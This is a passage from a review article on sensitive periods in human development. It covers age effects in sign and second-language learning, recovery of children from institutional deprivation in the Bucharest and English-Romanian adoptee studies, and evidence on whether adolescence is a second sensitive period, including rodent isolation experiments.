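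The type of error also changed with the age at which people started signing, but only for real signs. According to the fitted model, someone who has signed since birth makes about 51 per cent of these errors in handshape and 29 per cent in movement. For someone who started at 14, the figures are about 38 and 48 per cent. Late learners copied invented signs, which have no meaning, with the same mixture of errors as everyone else, so difficulty forming signs by hand does not explain the difference. In earlier experiments, late learners had made a related error, replacing a sign with one that looked similar but made no sense in the sentence. The ASL signs for "sleep" and "and", for instance, differ only in location.

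Cases of hearing children who grew up in isolation are better known but provide weaker evidence. Genie, an American girl, lived almost without human contact from the age of about 20 months until she was 13. She then learned many words but little grammar. Nobody knows how much English she had learned before her isolation or whether she overheard speech during it, and the severe abuse she suffered could have harmed her development in other ways. Deaf children in hearing families usually receive ordinary affection and care, so their difficulties are easier to trace to the lack of language. In the studies by Mayberry's group, late signers did as well as native signers on non-verbal tasks such as arranging blocks to match a pattern.

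### Learning a second language late

The best-known study of second languages is by Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport (1989). They asked native speakers of Chinese and Korean who had learned English as immigrants to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. Scores fell steeply with age of arrival among those who had arrived before about age 16 (a correlation of −0.87), but age of arrival made little difference among those who had arrived later (−0.16). Johnson and Newport took this difference as a sign that maturation governs language learning in childhood and has finished by adulthood.

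Later studies found that the decline in test scores with age of arrival changed slope at other ages, or not at all. *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* reanalyzed data from two groups of immigrants whose scores had seemed to support a critical period, using a method that tests whether the slope changes. The predicted pattern did not hold across both groups. Most such studies had fewer than 250 participants. Hartshorne and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 69 people, the size of Johnson and Newport's study, from their own much larger data. The results varied so widely that chance alone could account for the disagreements in the literature.

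A more basic problem, which larger samples don't solve, is that a person's final level depends on how fast they learned at every age since they started. To estimate the learning rate at each age, researchers need to test people who started at many different ages and have had many different lengths of experience.

Hartshorne and colleagues recruited participants with an online grammar quiz that predicted each person's native language and dialect of English. The quiz was shared more than 300,000 times on Facebook, and 669,498 people gave usable answers. Their scores came from 95 questions on which native speakers of 13 English dialects largely agreed. The main analysis covered 246,497 people who had grown up speaking only English, 45,067 immersion learners (some of them bilingual from birth), and 266,701 people who had learned English almost entirely outside English-speaking countries.

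Their model treats learning as a gradual approach to complete knowledge:

g = 1 − e^(−A)

Here g is the share of the grammar that a person knows, and A is all the learning they have done so far. A is the sum, over every year since the person was first exposed to English, of the learning rate at that age, r, times a factor E for how much English that kind of learner encounters. The rate r stays constant until an age t_c and then falls along an S-shaped curve. A computer searched for the values of t_c and of the steepness and position of the fall that best reproduced everyone's scores.

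In the formula, if E is 1 and r is 0.2 a year until age 17.4 and zero afterwards, a person who starts at birth has A = 0.2 × 17.4 = 3.48 and ends up knowing 97 per cent of the grammar. The figure is 92 per cent for someone who starts at 5, 77 per cent at 10 and 38 per cent at 15. The final level drops with every year of delay, even though the ability to learn is constant until 17.4.

In the real data, the best-fitting model had a constant learning rate until age 17.4 and a steady decline after that. It explained 89 per cent of the variation in the averaged scores. A model in which the rate never changed explained 66 per cent, and one with a single drop and no further decline explained 70 per cent. The drop came at nearly the same age for the questions that seven- and eight-year-old native speakers had already mastered (age 17.3) as for the harder ones (18.2).

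Learning also took much longer than most researchers had assumed. Native speakers kept improving slightly until about 30. Immersion learners who started by 10 or 12 reached about the same level as people bilingual from birth, but later starters had too little time to reach it before their learning slowed. Adults can still learn, and immersion learners who began in their late twenties eventually outscored the youngest native speakers in the sample, who were about seven.

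### The dispute over age 17

If the learning rate starts to fall at 17.4 years, as estimated, several older explanations for the decline are wrong. Puberty and the loss of synapses in the first years of life both happen too early to explain it. Girls also reach puberty before boys, but their learning rate did not fall sooner.

The psychologist Michael Frank pointed out in 2018 that the estimate had no margin of error and that the score weighted easy and hard questions equally. Chen and Hartshorne (2021) responded in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, using data from 1,131,401 people, a scoring method that accounted for each question's difficulty, and a more flexible curve that could fit gradual as well as sharp declines. They defined the critical age as the point where the learning rate has fallen to 95 per cent of its starting value. Their estimates were between 17.9 and 18.3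 years for every combination of scoring method and curve, and the 95 per cent intervals together ran from about 17.0 to 19.4.

Such intervals measure how much the answer would vary between similar samples of quiz takers. They do not account for the possibility that the quiz attracted unusual people, such as adults who were proud of how well they had learned English.

A few months later, van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, challenged the idea of one critical age for everybody. They fitted the original data separately for each type of learner. A smooth decline fitted better for people who spoke only English, bilinguals and those who had entered an English-speaking environment early. A sudden change fitted better only for later immersion learners, at age 19.0, and for people who had learned English outside English-speaking countries, at age 18.6.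 The researchers attribute both drops to schooling and other life changes rather than to a change in the brain.

Chen and Hartshorne's paper is the main defence of the original estimate, but it was published before this objection and does not settle it, because it also fits one learning curve to all groups together. Fitting the groups separately has a weakness too. For people who have heard English since birth, age and years of experience are the same number, so slower progress at 18 could mean either a lower learning rate or that little remains to learn. Distinguishing the two requires data from people who started later. Both sides find that these later starters slow down at 18 or 19, but they disagree about the cause.

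Having fewer opportunities to use English could plausibly explain the decline in learning in late adolescence. In the 2021 data, people who had started English later were less likely to call it one of their main languages. Chen and Hartshorne reply that this likelihood declines smoothly up to a starting age of about 30, with no bend in late adolescence, and that poor learning might lead people to use English less. Comparing countries where people leave school at different ages would be a better test, but even this sample may be too small for that. Among Russian speakers, the largest group of non-native speakers, 46 per cent of the combinations of age and experience contained too few people to analyse.

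Neither side's result shows when the critical period for a first language occurs. Almost everyone who took the quiz must have had a full language from infancy, and signers who learned their first language late show deficits after much shorter delays.

### Speech sounds in the first year

Learners settle into the sounds of a language much earlier than its grammar. Janet Werker and Richard Tees reported in 1984 that six- to eight-month-olds from English-speaking homes could tell apart pairs of consonants that English-speaking adults confuse. The consonants came from Hindi and Nthlakampx, an indigenous language of Canada. By 10 to 12 months, most infants from English-speaking homes could no longer tell them apart, but infants who heard these languages at home still could. Researchers call this change *phonetic narrowing*. It starts sooner for vowels, and by six months American and Swedish infants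 respond differently to English and Swedish vowels.

Perceptual narrowing is a form of learning as well as a loss. No two utterances of the same vowel are identical, so an infant who ignores differences that do not matter in the surrounding language can recognise words more easily. This becomes a disadvantage later, when another language uses a difference the listener has learned to ignore. James Flege and colleagues hold that adults keep an accent largely because they fit new sounds into the categories of their first language.

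If maturation limits accent, accents should change abruptly at some age of arrival, but Flege's group found no such break near 13. *It's input that matters most, not age* cites their study of Italian immigrants, in which accents differed between people who had arrived at 10 and at 18, and also between those who had arrived at 18 and at 26. Even people who had arrived at six had some accent, and its strength depended on how often they still spoke Italian.

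A few late starters sound native. In one study, 2 of 22 people who were first exposed to French at 18 or older matched native speakers in both listeners' judgments and acoustic measurements. Two women who had learned Egyptian Arabic in their early twenties, and had married Egyptians, convinced 8 of 13 teachers of Arabic that they were native speakers. Mayberry and Kluender argue that an absolute biological barrier would not allow such exceptions. But strong motivation and talent might compensate for a real decline in the ability to learn sounds.

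### Languages lost in childhood

Children who are adopted abroad usually stop hearing their first language as soon as they move. In 2003, Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested eight adults who were born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of three and eight. They could not pick out Korean sentences among sentences in other languages, and brain scans showed no response specific to Korean. The adoptees had spoken Korean for years before they moved, but they seemed to have lost it completely.

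Other tests do find traces. In 2014 Lara Pierce and colleagues scanned the brains of girls who had been adopted from China at about one year old and had since spoken only French. During the scans, the girls listened to the tones that distinguish words in Chinese. The tones activated the same region of the left hemisphere in these girls and in girls who still spoke Chinese, but not in girls who had only ever known French.

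Jiyoun Choi, Mirjam Broersma and Anne Cutler showed in 2017 that such traces can be useful. They trained 29 adults who had been adopted from Korea by Dutch families, and 29 adults born in the Netherlands, to distinguish three Korean consonants. The adoptees began no better but improved more. Those who had left Korea before they were six months old improved as much as those who had left after 17 months. Infants must therefore retain something about consonants before phonetic narrowing for consonants is visible.

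The conflict with the results from Korean adoptees in France may come from the tests. Recognising a sentence requires knowledge a person can use immediately, while relearning can reveal a trace too weak for that. *Toward a model of multiple paths to language learning*, by Pierce, Delcenserie and Morgan, proposes an early sensitive period for the sound system, which fits the traces found in adoptees' relearning of sounds. Vocabulary and grammar appear much easier to lose, though nobody has tested adoptees' relearning of grammar as thoroughly as their relearning of sounds.

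*From erosion to fluency*, on Chinese families in Australia, cites evidence that reduced or interrupted exposure in childhood can cause partial loss of a family language, leaving gaps in accent, grammar and vocabulary. Adults who emigrate rarely lose as much of their first language. A language learned early can therefore still be lost, and it seems to need years of further use before it becomes secure.

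### Sounds, grammar and vocabulary

Maturation, entrenchment and opportunity matter to different degrees for different parts of language. For *sounds*, entrenchment has the best support, because narrowing depends on what infants hear and accents depend on how much people still use their first language. The evidence from premature infants, described earlier, suggests that maturation limits when narrowing can begin. Early experience with the sound system of one language also evidently helps with another, even when it leaves an accent, and entrenchment does not account for this benefit. In a study of one ASL handshape, hearing people who had learned ASL as a second language perceived sharp boundaries between categories, as native signers did, while deaf people who had started late perceived them less sharply.

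The late signers provide the strongest evidence of a critical period for grammar, because 20 years of daily use did not make up for a childhood without language. The decline in second-language learning is harder to explain. If a first language interfered more with every year of use, the learning rate should fall throughout childhood, but Hartshorne and colleagues found that it stayed constant. *Input and Age‐Dependent Variation in Second Language Learning* reports that a computer simulation of first-language entrenchment reproduced the human pattern in grammar only when its learning rate also fell with age. This supports maturation as the cause only if people's circumstances could not have the same effect, and circumstances clearly matter. Among Korean immigrants to the United States, those with more American schooling did better on the regular rules of English grammar, and those who spoke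 more English than Korean did better on its irregularities.

Vocabulary shows little sign of a critical period. Adults keep learning words, and adolescents who had never had a language learned their first signs faster than infants. An early start still gives children an advantage while they are young. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* describes deaf children whose hearing parents learned to sign. Those who had seen ASL by six months had vocabularies as large as the comparison group's, even though many of their parents were still learning it.

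## How far can children recover from early deprivation?

Some children adopted from abroad lose contact with their first language and also leave an institution where they have lived for months or years. In many institutions, a few staff look after a large number of infants, who eat and sleep on a fixed schedule and get little response from adults. Researchers call this *psychosocial deprivation*, meaning that the child has food and shelter but little affection, conversation or play.

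Most studies of recovery compare children who left institutions early with children who left late. Barbara Tizard and colleagues, for example, followed children from British residential nurseries. At age eight, those adopted before they were four and a half had higher IQs than those adopted later. Early family life may have caused the difference, but adoptive parents may also have first chosen the healthiest or most responsive infants, who might have done better wherever they grew up.

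### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project removed this bias by choosing at random which children would go to families. It is still the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution. *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007) describes the design. The researchers screened 187 children in all six of Bucharest's institutions for young children and excluded 51 for medical reasons, such as genetic syndromes. The remaining 136 were between 6 and 31 months old, and nearly all had been abandoned at birth or soon after. The researchers drew numbers from a hat to assign 68 to foster care and 68 to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution.

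Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the researchers recruited and paid 56 foster families. Social workers visited the families often and encouraged them to commit to the child. The children were about 22 months old on average when they moved into foster care, and the oldest was 33 months. The researchers also followed children from the same city who had always lived with their own parents.

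One ethical objection to the trial is that half the children stayed in institutions although specialists in child development already favoured families. Many ethicists accept a trial only if experts are unsure which treatment is better. Nelson and colleagues (2007) respond that the earlier evidence came from fewer than a dozen small studies, none of them randomised, and that Romanian officials were divided and had invited the trial. The researchers also never prevented a child from moving to a family. A critic could reply that the officials' doubt doesn't show that experts were unsure. Several years after the trial began, Romania banned institutional care for children under two unless they were severely disabled.

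Because the researchers did not interfere with placements, only 20 of the 68 children in the care-as-usual group were still in institutions at 54 months, and all but 13 had been placed in families by age 18. The analyses still count every child in the group to which they were randomly assigned. They therefore compare early, well-supported family care with a mixture of institutional care and later family care, and probably underestimate the harm of staying in an institution.

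At 42 months, the foster care group averaged 85.7 on a test of mental development, the care-as-usual group 77.1 and the children who had never lived in an institution 103.4. *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports average IQs at age 18 of 73.5, 64.7 and 94.8, in the same order. At both ages, foster care had closed roughly a third of the gap between the other two groups. The scores at 18 come from a children's test without norms for that age, so the differences between groups are more informative than the scores themselves.

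The researchers had set out to improve the children's relationships with caregivers, not their IQ. The quality of early caregiving statistically accounted for about half of the effect on IQ at 18, and the security of the children's attachment to their caregivers accounted for 71 per cent. These shares overlap, and neither proves that caregiving or attachment caused the effect, because the children in foster care may also have had better food and schools.

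*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combines 7,088 measurements of children aged 30 months to 18 years. The table gives the foster care group's average advantage in standard deviations, a measure of how much children's scores vary. If the interval includes zero, chance alone could explain the difference.

| Outcome | Advantage of foster care | 95 per cent interval |
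|---|---|---|
| Reactive attachment disorder (rarely seeking comfort from a caregiver) | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Disinhibited social engagement (approaching strangers without caution) | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Height, weight and head size | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Anxiety and depression | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.42 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Electrical activity of the brain | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |
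| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.24 |

Most of these advantages stayed about the same size as the children grew up, but foster care reduced aggression and rule-breaking only in adolescence. Most reports of symptoms came from caregivers, and foster parents may describe a child more favourably than institutional staff do. This could inflate the effects on attachment, but it cannot explain the higher IQ scores.

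The result for brain activity conflicts with earlier reports from the same trial, which described more mature activity at ages 8 and 12 in at least some of the fostered children. The combined analysis used only one frequency band and only the electrode positions recorded at every age, so it may have missed a real effect.

When the children were about 13, McLaughlin, Sheridan and colleagues (2015) asked them to give a speech and do arithmetic in front of others (*Causal effects of the early caregiving environment*). These tasks normally raise blood pressure and the stress hormone cortisol, the human counterpart of the hormone that makes astrocytes mature in mice. The responses were weak in the care-as-usual group and stronger in the foster care group, though on several measures still weaker than in children who had never lived in an institution.

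### Does age at placement matter?

In *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019) report that foster care seemed to help most when it began before a certain age. That age was 12 months for stereotypies (repetitive movements such as rocking), 15 months for spoken language, 20 months for social skills as rated by teachers, and 24 months for secure attachment, IQ at 54 months and the cortisol response. They found no such cut-off for psychiatric symptoms or for getting on with other children.

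The evidence for any exact cut-off is weak. Chance decided whether a child went to foster care but not how old the child was at the time, so comparisons between early and late placements are observational even within this trial. The groups are also small, as the test scores of the fostered children show:

| Age at placement | Average score at 42 months | Average score at 54 months | Children tested at 54 months |
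|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 94.4 | 84.8 | 14 |
| 18 to 24 months | 89.0 | 86.7 | 15 |
| 24 to 30 months | 80.1 | 78.1 | 22 |
| Over 30 months | 79.7 | 71.5 | 8 |

At 42 months, the scores seem to drop between the second and third rows. At 54 months, the four groups did not differ significantly. The researchers also compared children who had moved before and after a cut-off age, trying cut-offs of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 months. For the scores at 54 months, only the cut-offs at 24 and 26 months gave a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and testing five cut-offs makes such a difference more likely to appear by chance. Too few children had moved before 18 months or after 28 months to test a cut-off outside that range.

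A gradual decline fits these data about as well. Scores at 42 months were about 0.85 points lower for each extra month in the institution. In 2007, Nelson and colleagues preferred the simpler conclusion that the earlier a child is placed, the better, and wrote that finding the limits of a sensitive period would take a larger sample with a wider range of ages.

The effects of age and of the length of deprivation are also hard to separate in these children. The researchers compared children who had spent similar amounts of time in foster care (18 months for those placed before 18 months of age, and 16 months for those placed later). The early group scored 89.6 and the late group 83.1, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Even a clear difference would not have shown whether the late group did worse because they were older when placed or because they had been deprived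 for longer.

The advantage of early placement across IQ, growth and brain activity combined also faded. It was clear at 42 months, smaller at 8 years and undetectable at 16. IQ alone may be an exception. At age 18, each month of delay was still associated with an IQ about 0.81 points lower, nearly the same difference as at 42 months, although the estimate was much less certain (p = 0.050).

By adolescence, a stable placement seemed to matter more. Of the 65 foster care children with follow-up data, 37 had left their original foster family by the assessment at 16 to 18. Those who stayed had higher combined scores for IQ, growth and brain activity, and fewer psychiatric symptoms. The two groups had been similar before the trial, but difficult behaviour in later childhood could have caused some placements to break down.

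### The English and Romanian Adoptees study

All the children in the Bucharest trial were at least six months old when they entered foster care, so the trial provides no evidence about earlier rescue. That evidence comes from the English and Romanian Adoptees study, which followed 165 children whom families in England adopted from Romania between 1990 and 1992, along with 52 children adopted within the United Kingdom before they were six months old. Most of the Romanian children had entered very harsh institutions in their first weeks and stayed for up to 43 months.

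This study had no random assignment, but the circumstances limited selection bias. According to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, virtually no children left these institutions until the Romanian government fell in 1989, so how long a child had been there depended largely on when the child was born. Adoptive parents could still choose among the children available, so some selection bias may remain.

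*Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that the risk of lasting cognitive and mental health problems rose abruptly at about six months of deprivation, a pattern found at every age tested. Children who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected. Many of those who had spent longer still had problems in their early twenties, including symptoms resembling autism and ADHD, disinhibited behaviour towards strangers, anxiety and depression.

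The evidence on intelligence is less consistent. *Do natural experiments have an important future* reports that cognitive impairment did not persist into adulthood, but Nelson, Zeanah and Fox list severe cognitive impairment among the problems that did persist in some children. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment* reports that brain scans of the adoptees as adults showed abnormal structure, which statistically explained part of both their lower IQ and their greater ADHD symptoms. These findings are compatible if most adoptees no longer scored in the impaired range but their average IQ remained lower.

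Some of the children showed "quasi-autism", a pattern that looked like autism at age four but often became milder. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports 26 adoptees with this pattern and another 75 who had spent more than six months in an institution without developing it. So about three-quarters of the severely deprived children did not develop quasi-autism, though some of them had other problems. *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder* reports that a quarter of the children with quasi-autism no longer had autistic behaviour by age 11. Long deprivation greatly raises the risk of lasting problems, but it does not determine how an individual child will turn out.

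The six-month step among the English adoptees and the two-year cut-offs from Bucharest need not conflict. The six-month step separates children who recovered almost completely from those at risk. The Bucharest cut-offs concern differences among children who had all been deprived for more than six months. The conditions also differed, since the English adoptees came from exceptionally severe institutions and moved to relatively well-off homes.

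### What animal studies add

Timing is easier to study in animals because experimenters can choose the age at which they separate an infant from its mother. Harry Harlow and colleagues reared infant monkeys away from their mothers, either alone or with other infants. The monkeys showed signs resembling depression and made the same movements over and over. Later contact with younger monkeys seemed to reverse many of these effects, even after extreme isolation.

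Harlow's isolated monkeys lacked all company, so their problems cannot be attributed to the loss of a mother alone. Later experimenters removed the mother but left the infant in its social group. The infants' behaviour was most disturbed if they lost her at one week, less so at one month and least at three months. Many abnormalities lasted into adulthood, when the monkeys also had less branching of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control. These results support a sensitive period in which losing care does the most harm, but they do not show by what age care must be restored.

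Rat mothers with too little nesting material give fragmented care and lick and groom their pups less. Michael Meaney and others have linked differences in licking to how the pups respond to stress as adults, and to chemical changes that affect which of their genes are active. These results have been influential because they suggest how early care could have lasting biological effects.

Rats that experience repeated, long separations from their mothers usually grow up to overreact to stress, whereas the children in the Bucharest care-as-usual group underreacted. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the absence of a caregiver may keep a child's stress response high for years, until it weakens. The tests also differ, since experimenters restrain or shock rats but ask children to give a speech. Findings among deprived children are mixed too. *Early childhood stress responses to psychosocial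 stressors* reviews four studies of adoption and institutional care, with two findings of raised responses, five of blunted ones and six of no difference. The rat studies make it plausible that early care shapes the stress response, but they are not enough to predict how a deprived child will respond.

### Deprivation and threat

Neglect and violence may harm children in different ways. Katie McLaughlin and Margaret Sheridan distinguish *deprivation*, the absence of input that a child needs, from *threat*, which is harm or the danger of harm, such as physical abuse or violence between parents. Deprivation resembles what kittens experienced in the experiments that withheld patterned light. McLaughlin and Sheridan expect deprivation to affect mainly language and complex thinking, and threat to affect mainly how children learn about danger and control their emotions.

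Brain studies partly support this distinction. *Maternal Childhood Abuse Versus Neglect Associated with Differential Patterns* cites a review in which threat, but not deprivation, was consistently linked to a smaller amygdala, a region involved in responses to danger. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* reports that threat has also been linked to earlier puberty and other signs of faster biological ageing, while deprivation has not.

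The separation is incomplete, however. *Testing Deprivation and Threat* (Carozza, Holmes and Astle, 2022), a preregistered analysis of a large group of British children, found that deprivation and threat were separate dimensions, but that early deprivation was related to adolescents' emotions as well as their cognition. Fewer kinds of deprivation showed this link as the children grew from infancy to middle childhood. Children from institutions also show some signs of faster ageing. The protective caps on their chromosomes shorten more quickly, and one study found unusually mature connections between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex.

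Part of the difficulty is that many children experience both neglect and violence, sometimes in the same institution. Measures of deprivation can also be too broad. Early versions of the model counted low family income as deprivation, but *Distinct Associations of Threat and Deprivation With Changes in Affective Control* points out that poverty only makes it more likely that a child will lack care or stimulation. The evidence supports asking which kinds of adversity a child has experienced, not just how many, but it does not show that each kind affects its own part of the brain.

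### Damage or adaptation?

Some biologists doubt that every lasting effect of adversity is damage. Ellis and Del Giudice (2019) argue that a child's stress response collects information about the surroundings and adjusts development to suit them. Where life is dangerous and unpredictable, maturing and having children early may be an evolutionary advantage, because waiting increases the risk of dying before reproducing. On this view, natural selection favoured children who could develop in more than one way, and a trait that looks like a disorder in a safe home may have been useful in a dangerous one.

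This account fits threat better than deprivation. Early puberty and quick detection of danger could plausibly help someone in a violent place. Approaching any available adult might also win a child some attention in an institution where staff keep changing, although the trial did not test this. Any benefit from a lower IQ or quasi-autism is much harder to see, and missing input explains these outcomes more simply.

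To support the adaptive account, researchers would need to show that the altered trait improves survival or reproduction in the harsh setting, or at least helps with a task that matters there. A link between adversity and an unusual trait is not enough, because damage could equally explain it. McEwen (2012) takes a middle position, that a change may be useful in one setting but become harmful if it persists in another. Either way, a child who has already moved to a safe family may still need treatment for a habit that was once useful.

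### Recovery by outcome

The ability to form an attachment recovers best. Foster care had its largest effect on reactive attachment disorder, in children who had spent most of their first two years without a steady caregiver. Anxiety and depression also improved, with no sign of an age limit within the range the trial covered. Body size improved too. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox gave a 12-month cut-off for recovery in growth, but age at placement had no significant effect on growth in the combined analysis.

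Early placement seems to matter most for secure attachment, language, the stress response and the control of repetitive movements, though the exact ages at which it matters could easily change in a larger trial. The English adoptees provide the strongest evidence for a time limit, because those who left institutions before six months did about as well as children who had never been deprived. Children who left later also made large gains, so the limit applies only to nearly complete recovery.

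ADHD symptoms persisted in both studies. In Bucharest, foster care did little to reduce them or to improve scores on most tests of *executive function*, the ability to plan, hold information in mind and resist impulses. IQ improved but stayed far below that of other Romanian children. Some of that gap may have come from poor nutrition or health before birth. Foster care could not undo that early harm, and random assignment does not separate it from the effects of the institution.

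Practical skills follow a similar pattern. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an analysis by Megan Hare and colleagues of 93 participants in the trial, when they were nearly 19 years old. The foster care group performed like typical 15-year-olds in communication, social skills and looking after themselves, while the care-as-usual group performed like typical 12-year-olds. Both groups were well behind those who had never lived in an institution.

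The most recent follow-up, at age 22, found a possible health risk of foster care. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 people from the foster care group with 46 from the care-as-usual group. The foster care group had a higher body mass index and larger waists. They also tended to have more metabolic syndrome, a combination of risk factors for diabetes and heart disease, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). Rapid catch-up growth after deprivation may contribute to these risks, so the researchers recommend continued health checks for people who spent early childhood in institutions.

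## Is adolescence a second sensitive period?

Most of the sensitive periods that biologists have dated fall early in life. Some psychologists, including Laurence Steinberg, argue that the brain becomes unusually sensitive to experience again in adolescence, which lasts from puberty until a person takes on an independent role in society. If they are right, schooling, friendship, stress and drugs could affect a 14-year-old more deeply than a 9-year-old or a 30-year-old.

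### Comparing three ages

*Adolescence as a Sensitive Period of Brain Development* (Fuhrmann, Knoll and Blakemore, 2015) sets out the evidence needed to show that adolescence is a second sensitive period. The same experience must have a larger or more lasting effect in adolescence than before or after it, so a study has to include children, adolescents and adults. Plasticity might rise to a separate peak in adolescence, stay high from childhood until adolescence ends, or decline steadily from childhood onwards. Under all three patterns, the effect would be stronger in adolescents than in adults, so only the comparison with children can show whether plasticity rises again.

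A peak in some ability or problem during adolescence is not enough to show that it is a sensitive period. At 35, people recall more events, even mundane ones, from between the ages of 10 and 30 than from earlier or later. The young brain may store memories better, but people of different ages also live through different events. Mental illness often begins early too. In one long-term study, half of the adults with a mental disorder had received a diagnosis before they were 15. But some of these illnesses could be delayed effects of harm in infancy, like the sleeper effects of early cataracts.

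Experiments with cannabis-like drugs in male rodents come closest to a full test of whether adolescence is a sensitive period. Animals that received the drugs from day 40 to day 65 were worse at recognising objects as adults. Those exposed from day 15 to day 40, or after day 70, did not have this deficit. The human evidence is weaker. In one study, people who used cannabis persistently lost more IQ points if they had started before 18, but anxiety or depression could have caused both the drug use and the decline, and the study included no young children.

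Fuhrmann and colleagues concluded that concrete evidence for sensitive periods in adolescence was "mostly lacking". *Youth mental health*, a German-language review, makes the stronger claim that several circuits involved in adolescent mental illness, including those for fear, stress and reward, meet the criteria for a sensitive period. Kolb also accepts that plasticity is heightened in adolescence, but acknowledges that the timing of its end has not been well studied.

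### The order in which the cortex matures

The case for adolescence began with the brain's slow development. In *Neurodevelopment of the association cortices*, Sydnor, Larsen and colleagues describe how development proceeds from the areas for sensation and movement to the association areas, which combine information from many sources and support planning and the understanding of other people. The prefrontal cortex is among the last areas to mature, and skills that depend on it also improve late. For example, adults are much better than adolescents at looking away from a target instead of towards it (*Trajectories of Response Inhibition Development in Adolescence*).

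Brain scans show turning points in this development, but at different ages for different measures. *How our brain cortex changes in the transition from childhood to adolescence* (Bownds, 2021) summarises a study by Dong and colleagues of which brain areas are active together. The main pattern of variation lay within the sensory and motor areas in children, but in adolescents it ran from those areas to the default network, a set of association areas, as it does in adults. The switch was sharpest at the transition between childhood and adolescence. Alexa Mousley and colleagues reported in 2025 that the way the brain's long-distance wiring develops changes at about ages 9, 32, 66 and 83, so the phase that includes the teenage years would last into the early thirties.

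A much larger study found that most of the change happens earlier. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of the human cortical functional hierarchy across the lifespan* (2026) used scans of 33,247 people, from preterm infants to 80-year-olds. The difference between sensory and association areas changed most in the first ten years of life, with further refinement into middle adulthood. None of these studies varied what people experienced, and a circuit can change rapidly on a biological timetable without being unusually sensitive to experience.

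Wagstyl (2024) also warns against reading too much into the way many features of the cortex vary together from sensory to association areas. Some of these correlations follow almost automatically from anatomy or the methods, and others have no known cause.

The adolescent frontal cortex goes through some of the same cellular changes as the visual cortex during its critical period. *Maturational Changes in Prefrontal and Amygdala Circuits in Adolescence* reports that in rodents the number of PV cells there stays about the same, but the cells grow more branches and receive roughly twice as much excitatory input. Perineuronal nets become more common around them, and fibres that release dopamine, a chemical important in learning from reward, are still growing into the area. In monkeys, however, excitatory synapses onto inhibitory neurons in one frontal area decline during adolescence, so the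 rodent pattern may not hold for primates.

The visual cortex also shows why such changes are hard to interpret. Stronger inhibition can help start a critical period there and later help end it. Perineuronal nets limit plasticity, and myelin may too. *Oligodendrocytes and myelin limit neuronal plasticity in visual cortex* reports that visual experience during adolescence alters how fast the cells that make myelin mature in mice. More myelin and more nets in a teenager's frontal cortex could therefore mean that plasticity is falling.

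### Young mice without company

Mice leave their mothers at about three weeks and then spend much of their time playing with other young mice. In *A critical period for social experience-dependent oligodendrocyte maturation and myelination* (2012), Manabu Makinodan, Gabriel Corfas and colleagues kept mice alone for the two weeks after weaning. These mice had thinner myelin than normal in their prefrontal cortex, had poorer working memory and interacted less normally with other mice. Putting them back with other mice did not reverse the changes. Mice isolated later stayed normal, according to Medical Xpress' *Study shows how early social isolation impairs long-term cognitive function* (2012).

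The isolated mice had less neuregulin-1, the protein that also regulates how easily PV cells fire. When the researchers removed one of the protein's receptors from the myelin-making cells of mice raised in company, those mice developed the same abnormalities. The loss of this signal therefore probably causes the abnormalities in isolated mice.

Adult myelin can change too. *Adaptive myelination from fish to man* cites a separate study in which eight weeks of isolation in adulthood thinned the myelin in the prefrontal cortex. Young mice therefore differ from adults in that less isolation affects them, and perhaps in how long the effect lasts.

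In *Prefrontal parvalbumin interneurons require juvenile social experience to establish adult social behavior*, Bicks, Yamamuro and colleagues (2020) isolated male mice from day 21 to day 35, then housed them in groups until adulthood. As adults, these mice spent less time investigating other mice. Two weeks of isolation in adulthood, followed by a month with other mice, left no such deficit. Four weeks with other mice reverses even the effect of 8 to 10 weeks of adult isolation on social behaviour. Another control group was never isolated but moved in with unfamiliar mice at day 35. These mice behaved normally, so the change of companions did not cause the deficit.

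In normal adult mice, PV cells in the prefrontal cortex became more active in the second before a mouse first approached another, but not when the other mouse approached. This rise was missing in adults that had been isolated when young. On day 35, when isolation ended, their PV cells had fired as readily as those of other mice. The difference appeared later because only the group-housed mice's PV cells continued to mature. When the researchers artificially activated the PV cells of 12 previously isolated adults, the mice again preferred a mouse to an object.

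*Dysregulation of prefrontal parvalbumin interneurons leads to adult aggression* reports a similar contrast for aggression. Mice isolated in adolescence attacked sooner and for longer as adults, but mice isolated in adulthood did not.

These experiments show a sensitive period that ends before adulthood, but they do not show that it belongs to adolescence. Fuhrmann and colleagues place adolescence in male mice from about day 25 to day 55, so isolation from day 21 starts before it. No group was isolated earlier, and isolating pups before weaning would also deprive them of their mother's milk and care. In rats, isolation between days 25 and 45 irreversibly changed exploration, but isolation before or after those ages did not. Male rats enter adolescence only at about day 40, so for them most of this period comes before adolescence. The sensitive period seems to be the age at which young rodents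 play, much of which is before puberty.

Sex may matter too. Bicks and colleagues tested only males because earlier work had not found lasting social deficits in females isolated at this age.

### Silencing part of the frontal circuit

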